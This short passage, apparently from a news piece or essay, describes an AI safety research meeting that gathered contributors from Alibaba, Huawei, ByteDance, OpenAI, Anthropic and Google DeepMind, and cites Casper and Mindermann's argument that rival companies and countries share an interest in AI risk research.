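The meeting served the human-conflict rationale in a way that its list of priorities does not, by bringing together contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Casper and Mindermann argue that rival companies and countries often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks, at least where it doesn't touch sensitive intellectual property. Agreeing on research is much easier than agreeing to limit weapons or slow a race, but it gives scientists from rival countries a reason to keep talking.
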